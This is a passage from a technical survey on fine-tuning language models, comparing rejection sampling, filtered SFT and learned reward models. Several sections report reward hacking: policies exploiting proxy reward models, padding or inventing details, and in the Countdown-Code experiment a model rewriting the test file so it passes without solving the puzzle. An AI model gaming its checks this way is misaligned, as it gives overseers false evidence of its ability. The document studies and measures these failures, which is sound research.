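"SFT learns a reward" and "SFT fits a distribution" describe the same updates to the same model, so we cannot use the equivalences to choose between them. The two descriptions can differ only in what we would expect to happen when someone uses the reward for another purpose.

If SFT learns a reward in a useful sense, that reward should rank new answers by quality. The evidence for this is mixed. Plain likelihood had almost no correlation with quality in Wulfmeier and colleagues' tests, and in the IRFT experiments the SFT model's implicit reward ranked fewer than half of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly. But Sun and van der Schaar successfully used the log-ratio between an SFT model and its starting point to choose harmless answers. Fitting the distribution of harmless answers could also explain this result, since SFT on those answers makes similar ones more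 likely.

RL gives a sharper test of whether SFT learns a reward or only fits a distribution. Both descriptions predict the same results when the SFT model is trained on its own reward. With the matching entropy bonus, the model is already optimal and should not change, but without the bonus, the policy should collapse towards the SFT model's most probable answers. The predictions differ for the reward in *Beyond Imitation*, which pushes the model further in the direction it moved during the second half of SFT. Going past the demonstrators has no obvious benefit if SFT only fits a distribution, but it could help if the change between checkpoints reflects what makes an answer good. It helped on all four models. This is the best evidence for a learned reward, although SFT may have stopped too early, in which case more passes over the demonstrations would have produced some of the same gain.

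Wang, Cheng and colleagues had trouble combining SFT with preference learning, although a shared reward should make this easy. Optimising both losses together gave poor results. When they alternated between the two stages instead, each return to SFT undid most of DPO's gains. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 11.9% after the second round of DPO, fell to 4.8% after more SFT, rose to 13.3% with DPO and fell again to 5.1%. The two stages may both train a log-ratio, but they evidently push it in conflicting directions.

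Wang, Bi and colleagues had more success when they combined demonstrations, each given a score of 1, with 20,000 scored answers in the same loss. On the newer leaderboard, Mistral-7B averaged 32.81 with the mixture, compared with 29.16 for the best two-stage version, which went through SFT first. Most of that lead came from one test of following precise instructions. The two-stage versions also appear to have gone badly wrong, since their answers were five to seven times as long as the SFT model's and their MT-Bench scores were lower. On the larger Qwen model, where the two-stage versions worked properly, the mixture's lead shrank to 1.26 points on the newer leaderboard and 0.71 on the older one.

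## The case for using reward scores to choose training data

Developers can also use a reward to choose the training data, without changing the SFT loss. They sample several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model or a checking program, and run ordinary SFT on the best ones. This may give them much of the benefit of reinforcement learning with a training loop as simple and stable as SFT.

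### Sampling, scoring and keeping

This procedure is usually called rejection sampling. Suppose a prompt asks what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost £2, and the model writes four answers. The reward model's scores here are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Program checking for £8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens are four groups of three, so they cost £8. | 1.9 | 1 |
| £8. | 0.7 | 1 |
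| Each pen costs 67p, so twelve cost £8.04. | 1.1 | 0 |
| 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = £18. | −0.8 | 0 |

A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer trains the model on the first answer. One who keeps every answer scoring above 1 also keeps the £8.04 answer, because the reward model overrated a tidy explanation that contains a rounding error. The program keeps both answers that reach £8, including the one that shows no working. In each case, the model trains on the kept answers as if they were demonstrations.

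The number of samples per problem also matters. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, four samples have about a 34% chance of including a correct solution, and 32 samples have about a 97% chance. But 32 samples also produce about 29 correct solutions to a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, so easy problems can take up far more of the training data than hard ones. To limit this, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) kept at most ten solutions per problem.

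### Repeating the cycle

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats the procedure with new samples from the latest model. Each round takes 2,048 prompts, samples *K* answers to each, and fine-tunes on the answer the reward model scores highest. The paper tests this on the Anthropic-HH dialogues, starting from LLaMA-7B after SFT. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts the preferred replies in held-out dialogues, so lower is better.

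| Model | Average reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| RAFT, *K* = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

The rewards come from the model that both methods trained against, so the human comparisons are better evidence. On 100 prompts, raters preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and that of the PPO model in the table 14 times. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's answer 44 times and PPO's 32 times. Memory limits also forced Dong and colleagues to train PPO with LoRA, whereas RAFT updated all the weights. This partly reflects an advantage of RAFT, which needs only one model in memory at a time, while PPO usually needs four.

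RAFT training captured only part of the gain available from selecting answers by reward. The best of 32 answers from the SFT model, before any RAFT training, had an average reward of 3.43, compared with 2.29 for single answers after RAFT. A developer who could generate 32 answers to every user's question would therefore get higher scores by selecting the best one each time, but RAFT needs the extra sampling only during training.

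Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples less often. The model writes a large batch of answers, then trains several times on those that score above a rising threshold before writing more. Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM, which uses a pass-or-fail check and restarts from the original model in every round. Restarting made little difference on the programming problems they trained on but gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

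Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics problems from MATH and programming problems from APPS. Training on the models' own correct solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so mathematics questions. They suspect that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would already write.

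Repeating the cycle helped on MATH. The largest model scored 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising, a sign of overfitting.

### Why filtered fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, put the general idea in their title. For language models, the link takes a few lines of algebra. Let μ be the model that wrote the samples, and let the reward *r* be zero or positive. For a given prompt, the policy's expected reward is

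$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

provided μ gives some probability to everything the policy might write. For any positive number *u*, *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

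If *r* is 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the last expectation is the average log-likelihood of the kept answers multiplied by the fraction kept. SFT on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward, as *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) emphasises. The same argument applies to RAFT if we define an answer's reward as its chance of beating *K* − 1 other samples.

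At the start of training, the policy is still μ, so the ratio is 1 and the bound is exact. The first SFT step therefore points in the same direction as an RL step would. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from μ.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half of the time, and the right lever always gives a reward of 1. If μ pulls each equally often, the right lever produces twice as many successful pulls as the left, so SFT on those pulls trains a policy to choose the right lever two-thirds of the time. The table compares the true expected reward with the bound.

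| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.11 |

Past two-thirds, the reward keeps rising but the bound falls, because the data still contain successful left pulls and their log-likelihood drops sharply as the policy makes them rarer. SFT on these data therefore stops at a reward of 0.83, below the maximum of 1.

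Drawing new samples from the improved policy solves this problem. That policy pulls right twice as often as left, and each further round of sampling and keeping only the successes doubles the odds, to four to one and then eight to one. After three rounds in total, the expected reward is 0.94. Singh and colleagues describe this as expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting the current model's answers by their reward and fitting the model to the result. If both steps are calculated exactly, neither can lower the bound.

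### Weighting old samples instead of drawing new ones

Qin and Springenberg aim for a similar effect with a fixed dataset. They introduce another distribution, *q*, and apply the same inequality to π_θ/*q*:

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This bound is exact when *q* equals the current policy, so importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) sets *q* to a slightly older copy of that policy. It multiplies the log-likelihood of each kept answer by *q*/μ, which makes old samples count as often as they would if *q* had generated them. In the lever example, the weight on left pulls shrinks as the policy makes fewer of them, and training ends with a policy that always pulls right.

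If *q* always equalled the current policy, the gradient would be the ordinary RL gradient, estimated from old samples. Such estimates are noisy because each answer's weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the policy multiplies each token's probability by 1.01, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg limit or smooth the weights, which makes training more stable but the bound somewhat looser.

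They tested iw-SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, which other researchers had selected for quality and diversity from 59,000 candidates. The SFT scores come from those researchers' model, s1.1, trained from the same checkpoint. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
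| SFT, forced to think for longer | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights for each token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights for the whole answer | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the ten-point lead over SFT amounts to three more correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, SFT with longer thinking did almost as well.

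The experiment also departs from the theory, which uses μ's probabilities to calculate the weights. Qin and Springenberg couldn't compute those probabilities because another developer's model had written the traces, so they used probabilities from the Qwen model before training instead. The weight of a trace therefore depends on how much Qwen's probability of producing it has risen since training began, which needn't reflect how often such a trace succeeds. In the lever example, the correction works only because we know that μ pulled both levers equally often. The weights in this experiment are closer to those of Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which also gives more influence to text that the model is already likely to produce.

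Simulated robots allowed a closer test, because a policy fitted to all the recorded behaviour could stand in for μ. In a kitchen task with few good examples, SFT on the top-scoring runs earned 45.6. Using finer quality scores to repeat better runs more often in the training data raised this to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. The finer scores probably mattered more than the weights, whose 3.6-point gain was smaller than the standard deviations of 4 to 9 points.

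### Filters in published pipelines

Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes large-scale rejection sampling with a reward model. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from the latest chat model. A reward model trained on human preferences scored them, and Meta used the top-scoring answer for SFT. Meta repeated this process, including a DPO stage, for six rounds.

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes a selection method that relies more on correctness. For the model's second round of SFT, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. Rules checked some answers, and the DeepSeek-V3 model judged others by comparing them with a known answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek restarted SFT from the base model.

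*CUA-Master* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a computer. Each round of SFT again starts from the same base checkpoint and uses verified records of completed tasks from that round and all earlier ones. SFT eventually plateaus, so *CUA-Master* then switches to RL, with rewards from programs that check whether the agent has completed the task.

R1's reasoning data, CUA-Master's task records and Olmo 3's coding solutions all come from tasks with a checkable outcome. They don't show how best to choose examples of advice or creative writing, where a developer has to rely on human raters, a reward model or a judge.

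### Rewards during pretraining

Reward scores can also shape pretraining, where discarding text does more harm because the model needs so much of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues scored pretraining text by features such as toxicity, the presence of personal information or compliance with a coding style. One of their methods, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" label before each segment based on its score. The model still learns to predict all of the text, but it also learns which kind of text follows each label. Users then begin their prompts with the "good" label.

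Conditional training reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten and preserved the model's abilities better than the other methods tested, including filtering out low-scoring text. It also beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The models were small by current standards, and any errors in the scores carry over to the trained model.

More recent methods take the reward from the text itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Microsoft have a model reason before predicting the next token in an existing document, and reward it when the prediction matches the text. They started with a model that could already reason, so this was continued training rather than pretraining from scratch.

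NVIDIA's *RLP* (2025) rewards a short piece of reasoning by how much it improves the prediction:

$$r=\log p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text, reasoning})-\log \bar p(\text{next token}\mid\text{text})$$

Here *p̄* is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. This reward gives credit for partial improvements, unlike a pass-or-fail match.

Both groups reported better results on reasoning benchmarks. Neither method trains a reward model on human judgements, so both avoid the errors of such a model, but their rewards don't measure the quality of the text. Reasoning that helps predict a false sentence gets the same reward as reasoning that helps predict a true one. Prediction rewards can teach a model to reason about its training text, but developers still need another way to choose which text is worth learning from.

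### Bad scores, lost variety and discarded answers

Any error in the reward passes into the training data. Even a solution with a correct final answer can contain wrong reasoning. When Singh and colleagues showed the model the answer to a hard problem and asked for a solution, they got many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, so they stopped giving it the answer. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of language-model agents, changes ReST to avoid training on lucky guesses. The revised method first finds sequences of actions that reliably earn high rewards, then picks the best run among those that follow these sequences.

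Dong and colleagues reply that filtering makes errors easier to catch, since developers can read the selected answers before training on them. Filtering also limits how far a single round can exploit a bad score. The KL divergence between the best-of-*K* policy and the model that wrote the samples is at most log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*, or about 2.5 for 32 samples. But repeated rounds can exceed this bound, and Sun and van der Schaar show that even one round of selection can over-optimise a bad reward model.

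A second objection is that training a model on its own best answers makes its output less varied. *Re-ReST* (2024) also warns that self-training can amplify a model's biases. In the lever example, repeated filtering eventually eliminates a choice that works half the time.

The measured effects are less severe. ReST-EM raised PaLM 2's accuracy on MATH from 44.0% to 48.8% when answers were chosen by majority vote among 64 samples, a method that helps only if the samples differ. The model was also more likely than before to find at least one correct solution at every number of samples tested, though its lead was usually largest with one. In RAFT, variety depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. With *K* = 8, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.250 to 0.230 at a temperature of 0.7 and rose to 0.263 at 1.0. Word pairs are a crude measure, since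 a model can vary its wording while repeating the same few ideas.

The most serious objection is that during SFT the model learns nothing directly from the answers the filter rejects. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, the problem drops out of training. Raising the probability of good answers must lower the probability of others, but SFT doesn't control which ones.

A practical reason to leave out the rejected answers is that training could push their log-probabilities down without limit, as with the score gap in SPIN, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the negative examples puts an upper limit on the objective and keeps training stable.

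Developers can also use how often the model fails without training on the failed responses. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats SFT as RL with a constant reward of 1 and without the baseline, or expected reward, that RL methods usually subtract. It adds a baseline equal to the model's current chance of success on the prompt. A demonstration therefore gets a weight of 0.9 if the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.1 if it succeeds 90% of the time, which concentrates training on prompts that the model has not yet mastered.

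In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with full RL. They trained Gemma-3-12B to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model, using either SFT on successful dialogues or GRPO, which also learns from failed ones. They then tested it on problems revealed piece by piece. Accuracy was 62.7% before training, 67.1% (±2 points) after filtered SFT and 69.9% (±1 point) after GRPO, so filtering achieved about three-fifths of the gain from RL. The comparison used only one round of filtering, while GRPO kept sampling from the updated model, so fresh samples may explain some of the difference.

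The two approaches also work together. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, then has the model write new endings and trains it on them with RL. On coding benchmarks, the method beat both ordinary GRPO and a version of ReST that used DPO.

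## The case for leaving learned reward models out

The strongest sceptics of reward models accept only scores that a program can compute, even for filtering training data. They recommend fine-tuning on good demonstrations, then running RL on tasks with checkable answers, without ever training a reward model. SFT has a fixed target, so a model can overfit the demonstrations but has no score to exploit. In RL, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one is unaffected by the style of the explanation. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and RL trains the policy to find the ones that raise its score. The developer also has to train, store and update another large network.

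The adversarial experiments give this position some support. RARO scored lower than training with a verifiable reward in every comparison. RAL clearly beat training with a verifiable reward only on the SMILES task, where plain SFT did better than both.

### Reasons that developers give

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek kept neural reward models, including those that score individual steps, out of the reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale RL, and retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the pipeline. The company trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by RL alone for 10,400 steps, using rule-based rewards for correct results and the right format, weighted equally. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

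DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, because it suspected that human-written solutions leave out reflection and checking. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand demonstrations.

DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general requests when training R1. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts. The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because training on them for longer risked letting the policy exploit them. In one documented run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming-contest problems. DeepSeek's practice therefore supports leaving reward models out only where a program can check the answer, and using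 them briefly elsewhere.

JetBrains comes closer to the full position. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model trained with SFT and then RL on about 260,000 prompts. They write that every prompt has an unambiguous programmatic check, so they did not have to train a reward model whose noise could dominate the gradient. Yet their verification system includes a language model that grades free-form answers. Using an existing judge avoids the work of training one, but a policy can still exploit it, as Bou and colleagues found when training against a frozen judge led their policy to write almost exclusively about oysters.

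### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout RL would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

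If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gold score *R* closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at first and *b* how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) for RL. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 samples. It returns to zero at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples. Best-of-*n* rarely uses that many, but RL can keep moving the policy for as long as training continues.

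Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Across proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, larger ones led to higher gold scores. For RL, *a* stayed the same at every proxy size, while *b* changed smoothly with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved.

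Random noise can't explain the decline after the peak. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy score brings an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the reward model's errors have the same variance as true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. Optimizing against such a model is wasteful, but it never lowers true quality. True quality falls only if the errors grow in the direction the policy is moving, so the noise that worries Kojic and colleagues is probably less dangerous than a consistent bias.

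*Chasing the Tail* (2025) modelled proxy rewards that misjudge different parts of the quality range, and found that over-optimisation came mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. A proxy that ranked the best 10% or so of responses correctly but misgraded all the others still came close to the ideal win rate at moderate KL divergence.

### The same effect in recent models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. RL ran for 600 steps with a KL penalty. They expressed the proxy and gold scores in standard deviations and measured the share of the proxy's gain that had no matching gain in the gold score. They also asked the models factual questions and questions about 300 nonexistent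 things, including studies and towns.

| Policy | Proxy reward model | Proxy gain without gold gain | Correct on factual questions | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen after SFT | – | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama after SFT | – | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen after RL | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama after RL | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
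| Qwen after RL | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama after RL | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below a peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. But the policies' behaviour changed a lot even while the average score stayed level. The Llama proxy gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it learned to explain how to look an answer up instead of giving it. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, though the SFT models already invented details so often that RL could not make this much worse.

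More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses with normally distributed rewards, using comparisons that cover only some of them. They prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, *K* the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. With *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

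They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Each proxy's best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, although plain log *M* fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The tests involved selecting or reweighting existing samples, not training a policy.

Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions peaked at a gold score of 31.2% on a separate test at about step 240. By step 600, its score on the training rubric had climbed to 72%, but its gold score had dropped to around 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

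The nearest comparison between a program and a learned checker comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies with different verifiers and used GPT-4o to re-mark samples of their answers. When the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to check answers, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's marks after about 450 steps. The two stayed close with a rule-based checker and with a model that had not been fine-tuned as a verifier, so the fine-tuning seems to have made the checker easier to fool.

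### How demonstrations could bring the problem forward

Training usually introduces a learned reward only after SFT. RFT, RARO and RAL introduce one while the model is still learning from demonstrations, so the model can start exploiting it sooner. SFT's loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrators, but a frozen reward can keep rising past that point. Sun and van der Schaar saw the result when they used rewards trained directly on demonstrations to select answers, and the selected answers got worse as the number of candidates grew.

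Errors from the demonstration stage could also last longer. Preference learning and RL usually apply a KL penalty when the policy drifts from the model that stage produced. If that model has already learned to pad its answers, the penalty will help preserve the padding. This is an inference from how the penalty works, since the experiments with RFT, RARO and RAL did not include any later stage.

A reward learned from demonstrations may also be least accurate at ranking the best answers, where *Chasing the Tail* found that accuracy matters most. Its training data contrast demonstrations with the policy's output and never rank one good answer above another. Early in training, the differences are large and easy to learn. As the policy's answers approach the demonstrations in quality, the remaining differences are more likely to be stylistic.

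Using an implicit reward, as IRFT and SPIN do, doesn't remove the risk of overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for RL also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.

### Retraining the judge and limiting its view

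Supporters of learned rewards reply that most of this evidence concerns frozen reward models. In the experiments with GAD, which trains a student to imitate a teacher's text, the student exploited the judge only when the judge was frozen.

Retraining doesn't always work so well. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a proxy reward model to predict scores from a stronger expert model. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust. GAD may have done better because it updates its judge throughout training, whereas here the policy trained for a long time against each version of the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining on new human feedback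 slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. DeepSeek also wanted to avoid the expense of frequent retraining.

Another reply is to hide any information the judge might misuse. For instance, RAL's judge isn't shown the policy's reasoning. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on story writing. A judge that read whole stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Training was steadier and reached a higher reward when the judge instead read short descriptions of plot, style and tone. But the developer then has to decide in advance which features matter, and the judge can't correct a fault that the descriptions omit.

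### Multiplying a checker by a judge

Damani and colleagues designed their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), for tasks with both demonstrations and a checker. The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf 1[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

where φ extracts the features that the judge may see and *D* is the judge's probability that they came from a demonstration. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The judge trains alongside the policy and needs to learn only from answers that pass, since its score has no effect on the others.

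The average reward is the policy's pass rate multiplied by the average judge score among its passing answers. (The published formula averages the judge score over all the policy's answers, which gives the same result only if passing and style are independent.) Because the reward is a product, Damani and colleagues use *D* itself and not its log-odds. Log-odds are negative whenever the judge rates an answer as probably the model's. If a passing answer received −2 and a failing one received 0, the policy would get a higher reward by failing. *D* lies between 0 and 1, so every passing answer's reward stays positive and no larger than the checker's. Using *D* also avoids the noise that unbounded log-odds can cause.

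One test of resistance to exploitation used Countdown-Code, where the policy returns both a solution file and the file that tests it. During training, the checker runs whatever test file the policy returns, so the policy can pass by rewriting the test. The scores in this example are invented.

| Attempt | Passes the check? | Judge's score | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
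| Rewrites the test file | Yes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Tries the puzzle and fails | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding the two rewards would give cheating twice the reward of an honest failure. Multiplying them reduces the reward for cheating to almost nothing, but it is still slightly higher than the reward for failing, so the method depends on the policy solving some of the puzzles honestly.

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been through SFT. When trained by RL with the flawed checker alone, it soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the tests instead. Adding a KL penalty hardly helped, and exploitation stayed above 96% at every strength tried. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy reached by training with an uncorrupted checker. Exploitation rose briefly around step 30, then fell to 1% by the end, probably because the judge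 had learned to recognise edited tests as the policy's work. Training on the judge's score alone led to little cheating but no real gain in accuracy.

About 10% of the demonstrations contained the same cheat, so the examples didn't have to be perfect. In theory, though, an ideal judge would score cheating higher whenever the policy cheated less often than the demonstrators. The policy should settle near 10%, so the 1% result is better than the theory predicts. The exploit was also easy to detect, because the judge's input included the altered test file. A developer who knew about the flaw could run the original tests instead. VARL would be more valuable against exploits that nobody anticipated, but it can catch them only if they look different from the demonstrations.

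On Python bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as human programmers'. A model trained by RL with unit tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program, even though it was prompted not to. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training remains unstable and took considerable engineering effort. A sceptic would still see VARL as a concession, because it brings back a judge that someone has to train and maintain.

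### Scoring the student with a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation avoids training a judge by using a stronger model's token probabilities. The student writes a response, and the teacher reads it and reports how likely it would have been to choose each token. The score for token *a* after text *s* is

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A token scores 0.69 if the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, and −3.0 if the teacher gives it 0.01 and the student gives it 0.2. Summed over a response, these scores equal the log-odds an ideal judge would assign to the response having come from the teacher rather than the student, so maximising their average minimises the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. GAD has to train a judge because its teacher's probabilities are hidden.

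Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) directly compares on-policy distillation with RL. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on teacher models' written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL on mathematics and code raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teachers, which had themselves been trained with RL.

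This distillation method uses a reward without training a reward model. Minimising the reverse KL divergence gives the same solution as KL-regularised RL with β = 1 and the reward log(π_teacher/π_ref), which is the teacher's implicit reward. Any bias the teacher picked up from a learned reward can therefore pass to the student, and Qwen3's largest models had trained partly on a reward model of human preferences. However, the student can't push the implicit reward up without limit, because the RL objective is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly. For the same reason, the method doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher, so it can't produce the first strong model.

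### Tasks without a checker

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, and DeepSeek names writing as an example. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on human-annotated demonstrations and ran RL for only a few hundred steps.

R1's results suggest that a strict ban on learned rewards would sacrifice gains on open-ended tasks. An earlier, reasoning-focused RL stage raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The final stage, which included preference rewards, raised it from 62.1% to 87.6%, while mathematics scores barely changed. The reward models may not account for all of that gain, because the final stage also changed the mix of prompts and the benchmark's judge is a language model. *Where and What to Reward?* also found that open-ended gains required a reward model.

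A model trained with checkable rewards can also get worse in ways those rewards don't measure. The table shows Kojic and colleagues' results for the version of Mellum 2 that answers without extended reasoning.

| Test | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 29.9% | 41.7% |
| Using tools over several turns | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| Preferred to a Qwen2.5-7B model in conversation | 66.7% | 68.1% |
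| Noticing false premises | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests (lower is better) | 8.4% | 23.1% |

The RL prompts covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. The model earned no reward for refusing harmful requests, and no KL penalty kept it near the SFT model, which probably explains why its compliance with such requests nearly tripled. A developer could add demonstrations of refusals after RL and still avoid a learned reward. But programs can't easily judge whether a refusal is appropriate, so RL on refusals would again need a person or another model to score them.

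## Whether a learned reward adds anything to likelihood training

A policy may gain nothing from a reward model even if it never exploits the model's errors, because the reward model learned about the task from a dataset that the policy could have trained on directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove several versions of this objection in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, then ask why experiments repeatedly contradict it.

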